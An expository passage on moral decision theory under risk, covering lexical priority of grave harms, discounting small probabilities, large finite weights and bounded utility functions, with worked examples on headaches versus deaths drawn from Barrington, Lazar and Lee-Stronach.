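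This tie is harmful because the pink dose is worse for the patient and no better for anyone else. We could set the threshold between the two risks, perhaps at one in 50 million, so that only the pink dose's risk counts. We would then rank the ordinary dose above no vaccination, and no vaccination above the pink dose. But if a better vaccine arrived, with a risk of one in a billion, we would have to lower the threshold to rank it above the ordinary dose, and the ordinary dose's risk would then count too. We would now rank no vaccination above the ordinary dose, only because a third vaccine had become available.

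Discounting also hides differences in how bad the ignored outcomes are. Suppose a surgeon can treat a depressed patient with either of two implants. Each has a 49.9% chance of curing her, depending on her genes. Either implant also has a 0.2% chance of malfunctioning and paralysing her, in which case the second would still cure her depression but the first would not. The surgeon should choose the second, but if the surgeon ignores the possible malfunction, the implants count as equally good. A rule in favour of dominant options would not help, because each implant does better than the other for some genes.

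Barrington's most extreme example is a car with a device that will set off all the world's nuclear weapons if the driver hits somebody. The chance of hitting somebody on the way to work is small enough to ignore in an ordinary car, and the device does not increase that chance. The discounter is therefore as willing to drive the nuclear car as the ordinary one.

When two options have the same vector after discounting, the agent could break the tie by comparing their full vectors, including the ignored outcomes. She would then inject the ordinary vaccine, choose the better implant and drive the ordinary car rather than the nuclear one if she has both. But the tie-breaker works only when the options are otherwise exactly equal. If the pink dose stings a little less, it has the better vector after discounting, and she injects it despite a hundred times the risk of death. If the nuclear car is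 the only one she has, she still drives it to avoid losing a day's pay.

Ignoring risks because they are abnormal leads to the same ties. Suppose you could drive to the pharmacy in either of two cars, and the brakes of one are a hundred times more likely to fail. If brake failure is abnormal enough in both cars, the rule gives it no weight in either and permits you to take the more dangerous one.

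Ignoring a possibility also affects choices that have nothing to do with the weightier duty. Suppose you have promised not to play the trumpet when your housemate is at home. He sleeps at home one night a year, at random, and you may ignore probabilities below 1 in 350, so you may play tonight. A rich friend then offers you a bet that pays $1 billion if your housemate is at home and costs you a penny if he isn't. The bet is very favourable, but because you are ignoring the only state in which you would win, it looks like a certain loss. If you lower the threshold so that you can take the bet, the chance of breaking your promise counts too, and you may no longer play.

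Barrington concludes that we should exclude acts instead of possibilities. On his theory, Filtered Maximization, the agent first rules out acts that carry too great a risk of violating a duty. She then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value, taking every possibility into account. The ordinary vaccine is now better than the pink one because it is less likely to kill, and a day's pay no longer justifies driving the nuclear car. But the duty has priority only when an act's risk is above the limit. Below it, enough relief from headaches can make up for a small risk of death. A limit on single acts also allows the court to convict each of the two defendants while forbidding it to convict both, so the filter would have to cover sequences of acts too. Huemer would avoid a limit by giving the weightier reason a large but finite weight *W* when it certainly applies and *p* × *W*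 when it applies with probability *p*, so that small risks count for little.

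## Bounded utilities and large finite weights

Huemer's weight *W* is a finite number. When outcomes are certain, ordinary numbers can reproduce a whole lexical ranking if the number of lesser harms is limited and the graver harm has a large enough weight. If the number of lesser harms is unlimited, we can limit their total disutility so that it never reaches that of the graver harm.

### Large weights

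If each death counts for −*M* and each headache for −1, their sum reproduces the lexical ranking when *M* times the smallest difference on the first tier is greater than the difference between the highest and lowest values on the second. This condition is also necessary if any number of headaches can occur with any number of deaths.

In a town where up to a million people might have a headache, the smallest difference on the first tier is one death and the range of the second tier is a million headaches, so *M* must be greater than a million. If *M* were exactly a million, one death and no headaches would tie with no deaths and a million headaches. The score for cinema seats met the same condition.

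Large weights produce no harmful ties, because every headache lowers the score by 1 however many people die. They also avoid such ties under worst-off-first rules. Suppose the three farmers' welfare levels are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and we score an outcome by 31 times the lowest level plus the total. The total can vary by at most 30, so a rise in the lowest level always outweighs any fall in the total. The lowest level is 1 with or without the flood, but the score is 31 + 21 = 52 without it and 31 + 5 = 36 with it.

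The condition fails under risk because two options can differ in expected deaths by an arbitrarily small amount. If *M* is a billion, a chance *p* of one death counts for as much as *p* × 1,000,000,000 headaches. A one in 2,000 risk of a death then counts for as much as 500,000 headaches, and an agent should accept it to spare everyone in the town a headache. If *M* is a trillion, only risks below one in a million can be worth taking, but no finite *M* reduces that limit to zero.

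For any fixed, finite list of options, some *M* is large enough to reproduce the lexicographic ranking. If every probability is a multiple of one in a billion, any *M* above 10¹⁵ does so for the town. A more precise estimate of the risks would require a larger *M*.

Departing from the lexical ranking is often an improvement. With *M* at a billion, the extra ten-billionth of an expected death at the festival counts as much as a tenth of a headache, so the town can choose the park with better sound. In the farmers' case, silt that raises Ana's level by 0.001 adds 0.032 to the score, while her neighbours' losses subtract 16, so she should leave the gate shut, although leximin and maximin both rank opening it higher.

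But the same *M* has to work for both small risks and large numbers of headaches. The drive to the pharmacy has a one in 100 million chance of killing somebody, so it is worth making to cure one friend's headache only if *M* is below 100 million. A death is worse than a headache for each of eight billion people only if *M* is above eight billion. Anyone who uses this method and would make the drive has to accept that 100 million headaches are worse than a death.

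### Harms that add up to a limit

We can get both verdicts by letting each further headache count for less. Let a death have a utility of −1 and let *n* headaches together have a utility of

−0.001(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The first headache has a disutility of 0.0001, and each one after that adds nine tenths as much as the one before.

| Number of headaches | Total disutility | Added by the next headache |
|---|---|---|
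| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | about 0.00065 | about 0.000035 |
| 100 | about 0.00099997 | about 0.000000003 |
| 1,000 | just under 0.001 | about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

The total never reaches 0.001, so no number of headaches is even a thousandth as bad as a death. A chance *p* of a death has a disutility of *p*, so preventing enough headaches can justify the risk if, and only if, *p* is below one in 1,000. For example, a risk of one in 2,000 is worth taking to prevent ten headaches, because 0.0005 is less than 0.00065. The drive to the pharmacy is worth making for a single headache, provided nobody else has one.

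This function also avoids the ties that infinite disutility produced. The doctor's three drugs have different expected utilities, and the safest drug is best. Two deaths are worse than one, and each headache makes an outcome at least slightly worse. All the utilities are finite, so preferences among lotteries satisfy continuity. Knutsson notes that for this reason some philosophers would probably call the death "superior" in badness to the headaches rather than lexically worse.

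### Lazar and Lee-Stronach's defence

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, use this kind of function to defend absolutism, such as the claim that we should always save a life rather than prevent any number of temporary, mild headaches. Critics had argued that nobody who accepts this claim can deal sensibly with risk. Lazar and Lee-Stronach reply that absolutists can do this with orthodox expected utility theory. Smith and Barrington both attribute the bounded construction to them. The formula above is only one example, since any total that keeps rising towards a low enough limit would work.

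Knutsson credits the idea of diminishing value to Erik Carlson in 2000 and Wlodek Rabinowicz in 2003, who used it to explain how one good or bad could outrank any amount of another. Lazar and Lee-Stronach later applied it to the problem of risk. The argument for infinite disutility relies on the assumption that every headache adds the same amount. Without this assumption, an absolutist can maximise expected utility in the ordinary way.

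In Barrington's illustration, violating a duty has a value of −10 million and the total value of lesser goods can never exceed 1,000. The agent never takes a risk of more than one in 10,000 of violating a duty for the sake of lesser goods, but may take a smaller one if enough is at stake. She still counts the risks she takes, so she prefers the ordinary car to the nuclear one. Lee-Stronach adds that his earlier case for ignoring small risks depended on the limitations of human decision-makers. A bounded function also works for an agent who can consider every possibility.

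How much risk is acceptable depends on where we set the limit. In his thesis, Lee-Stronach sets it at the full value of a life. A donor has $1,000, which could pay for mosquito nets or cure 10,000 headaches. Saving a life is worth 10 units, and curing the headaches is worth about 5. If the nets are mostly defective and have only a 1% chance of saving a life, they are worth 0.1, and the donor should cure the headaches. But she should also cure the headaches if the nets have a 40% chance of saving a life, because that chance is worth only 4. Few people who give life priority over headaches would agree. Setting the limit at a thousandth of a life avoids this result, but the idea of priority gives us no reason to choose a thousandth over a millionth.

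### Almost equal outcomes

Because the total flattens out, enormous harms can barely change it. After 1,000 headaches, the next billion together add less than 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹, so the agent is almost indifferent to inflicting them. The outcomes still differ in value, and the function satisfies Strong Pareto, but almost any other consideration can outweigh the difference. If stubbed toes have a separate limit and the first stubbed toe counts for a millionth, the agent should inflict the billion extra headaches to spare one person a stubbed toe. On a computer, the outcomes can tie exactly, because standard double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 0.9ⁿ to 1 once *n* passes about 355, giving every larger number of headaches the same score.

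The function can also favor a gamble that gives every patient worse prospects. Suppose 1,000 people have headaches. One treatment would cure all but ten of them, chosen at random. Another has an even chance of curing everybody or nobody. The first leaves a disutility of about 0.00065 and the second has an expected disutility of about 0.0005, so the agent should choose the second, even though it raises each patient's chance of keeping the headache from 1% to 50%.

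Suppose each headache's contribution falls more slowly, so that the eight-billionth headache still counts half as much as the first, and the limit is still 0.001. The first headache then has a disutility of only about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the drive to the pharmacy is worth making only if it relieves about 115,000 headaches. Raising the limit to the disutility of a death would reduce this number to about 115, which is still too many for someone who would make the drive for one friend. So if we want headaches to count roughly equally across the world's population, we face the same conflict that made a large weight unsatisfactory.

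Near-ties are more disturbing when the bounded good is important. In a case that Barrington adapts from Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, the duty not to kill has priority over saving lives, which has priority over money. Saving one life is worth a million units, saving any number of lives is worth less than five million units, and a dollar is worth one unit. Gary runs a charity and will save five million lives by going to work. If he takes a car that removes carbon from the air, he will save one more life but spend an extra dollar. The first life accounts for a million units, so the other 4,999,999 are worth less than 0.8 units each on average, and one more is worth even less. On these values, Gary should keep the dollar rather than save the extra life. In *Absolutism and its Limits* (2023), Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn agree that bounding trivial goods looks more promising than making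 lives infinitely important, but argue that it "poses myriad problems".

### People the choice doesn't affect

With this bounded utility function, the value of relieving a headache depends on how many other people have one. If your friend is the only sufferer, driving to the pharmacy prevents a disutility of 0.0001. If 1,000 other people have headaches you can't relieve, the drive prevents a disutility of only about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰, and the risk to other people on the road easily outweighs that. Since far more than 1,000 people have a headache at any time, an agent who counted all of them would almost never take even a tiny risk to cure one.

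Such a function satisfies Anonymity, so Smith's objection that it values different people's well-being differently is not quite right. If twenty people have headaches, curing any one of them is as valuable as curing any other. The problem is that each person's headache counts for less because the others have headaches too.

Letting unaffected people make a difference in this way violates separability. Philosophers often defend separability by pointing out that a couple deciding whether to have a child needn't find out how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Similarly, it seems that you shouldn't need to know how many ancient Egyptians had headaches to decide whether to drive to the pharmacy.

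Barrington argues that the conflict is general. He shows that anyone who accepts even weak lexicality, which he calls "Superiority", has to reject separability, continuity, transitivity or Weak Agglomeration. Weak Agglomeration is the principle that if one option is better than another in each of several choices, regardless of what happens in the others, then taking the better option every time is better than taking the worse option every time.

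One of his examples comes from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match. According to Superiority, we should rescue him however many people are watching. Barrington's argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a million people are watching and there is only a small chance that the rescuers can open Jones's door, perhaps one in a million. By continuity, if the chance is small enough, it is better to leave the match on.
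2. Now suppose many stations are in the same position, each with its own viewers and its own trapped worker. By separability, it is better to leave each match on, whatever happens at the others. By Weak Agglomeration, leaving them all on is better than interrupting them all.
3. Suppose instead that all the matches are already off. We can send one medic to each station, with a one-in-a-million chance of success at each, or send all the medics to one station and certainly rescue one worker. With ten million stations, we should expect about ten rescues if we spread the medics out, and the chance of at least two is about 99.95%. By continuity, spreading them out is better if there are enough stations.
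4. By transitivity, letting all the viewers watch is better than certainly rescuing one worker. This contradicts Superiority.

A strict lexicographic ranking blocks the first step because it violates continuity. Someone who ignores small probabilities can accept that step but has to reject Weak Agglomeration, since a rescue has a negligible chance at each station but is almost certain across all of them. A bounded function blocks the second step. The enjoyment of the first million viewers may be worth more than a small chance of rescuing Jones, but another million viewers add almost nothing. If Jones's pain has a large but finite weight, the argument succeeds, and the enjoyment of enough viewers outweighs the pain.

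Separability and the belief that no number of headaches is as bad as a death are both hard to give up. Barrington's argument shows that a defender of the bounded function has to explain why other people's headaches should matter to the choice, but it doesn't show which of the principles is false.

### What should count towards the limit?

Lee-Stronach develops the problem in a case he calls Windfall. The donor has already given $1,000 to cure headaches and now receives another $1,000. If the headaches she has already cured count towards the limit, curing more is worth about 0.001, and she should pay for the mosquito nets, which are worth 0.1. If they don't count, curing more is worth about 5, as before.

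Neither a permanent count of headaches nor one that restarts with every choice works. A permanent count makes the value of a choice depend on headaches from the distant past. Restarting the count makes paying for the same aspirin in instalments worth more than paying for it all at once. Restarting also undermines the priority of life, because under the earlier formula 10,000 choices that each prevent one headache would have a combined value of 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, which is the disutility of a death.

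One possible explanation is that headaches matter because they endanger lives, for instance by making drivers and doctors more careless, so the first cures might do more for public safety than later ones. Lee-Stronach finds this tenuous. It would also make the value of a cure depend on how many headaches there are in society rather than on how many one donor has already cured, since one donor's cures have a negligible effect on safety. The explanation also leaves out the pain of headaches, which would remain even if they endangered nobody.

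Seth Lazar bases his explanation on respect. Suppose the donor's second gift would go to the same headache sufferers, while a person at risk of malaria has received nothing. Helping the first group again might show disrespect to that person, so the reason to help them is weaker, even though the aspirin does as much good as before. But Lee-Stronach points out that Lazar keeps the value of each person's well-being constant. Enough headaches could then outweigh a life in a single choice, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

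Lee-Stronach prefers to start from Alex Voorhoeve's principle of Aggregate Relevant Claims, under which we compare people's claims to help one by one and disregard any claim that is much weaker than a competing one. A person whose life we could save can reasonably object if we let her die to cure headaches, however many other people have them. On Lee-Stronach's proposal, headaches count towards a limit only when they compete with something much more serious, now or in the future. The earlier cures count if the same claims are still competing at the time of the second donation, but the count restarts if everyone involved is new.

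This approach handles unaffected people well. We can't help the ancient Egyptians or living people beyond our reach, so their headaches don't compete with anything. The approach may also help in Gary's case, because the value of saving lives needs no limit when it competes only with a dollar. But within a single choice, additional headaches still add less and less to the total. If one programme cures 1,000 headaches and another cures a billion, an extra one-in-a-trillion risk of death is enough to make the second worse.

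Making the limit depend on which claims compete also lets irrelevant options change the decision. Suppose programme A cures 1,000 headaches, programme B cures 500 headaches and 100 hangnails, and a hangnail is a tenth as bad as a headache. With no limit, A is better, by 1,000 to 510. Now add a third programme with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a life. Headaches and hangnails both become subject to limits, and if each has its own limit, B becomes better than A, because the hangnails add more than the extra 500 headaches do. The third programme is worse than either, yet adding it reverses their ranking, which violates Alpha.

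Restarting the count also allows small risks to accumulate. Suppose each of 10,000 treatments cures one person's headache and has a one in 20,000 chance of killing somebody else, with different people each time. Each treatment is permissible because it prevents a disutility of 0.0001 and adds an expected disutility of 0.00005. Together, the treatments would cause an average of 0.5 deaths. As a single plan they would be forbidden, because 10,000 headaches can never justify more than a one in 1,000 risk of death. Lee-Stronach describes his proposal as only a sketch, and it still leaves open whether to judge the treatments one by one or as a plan.
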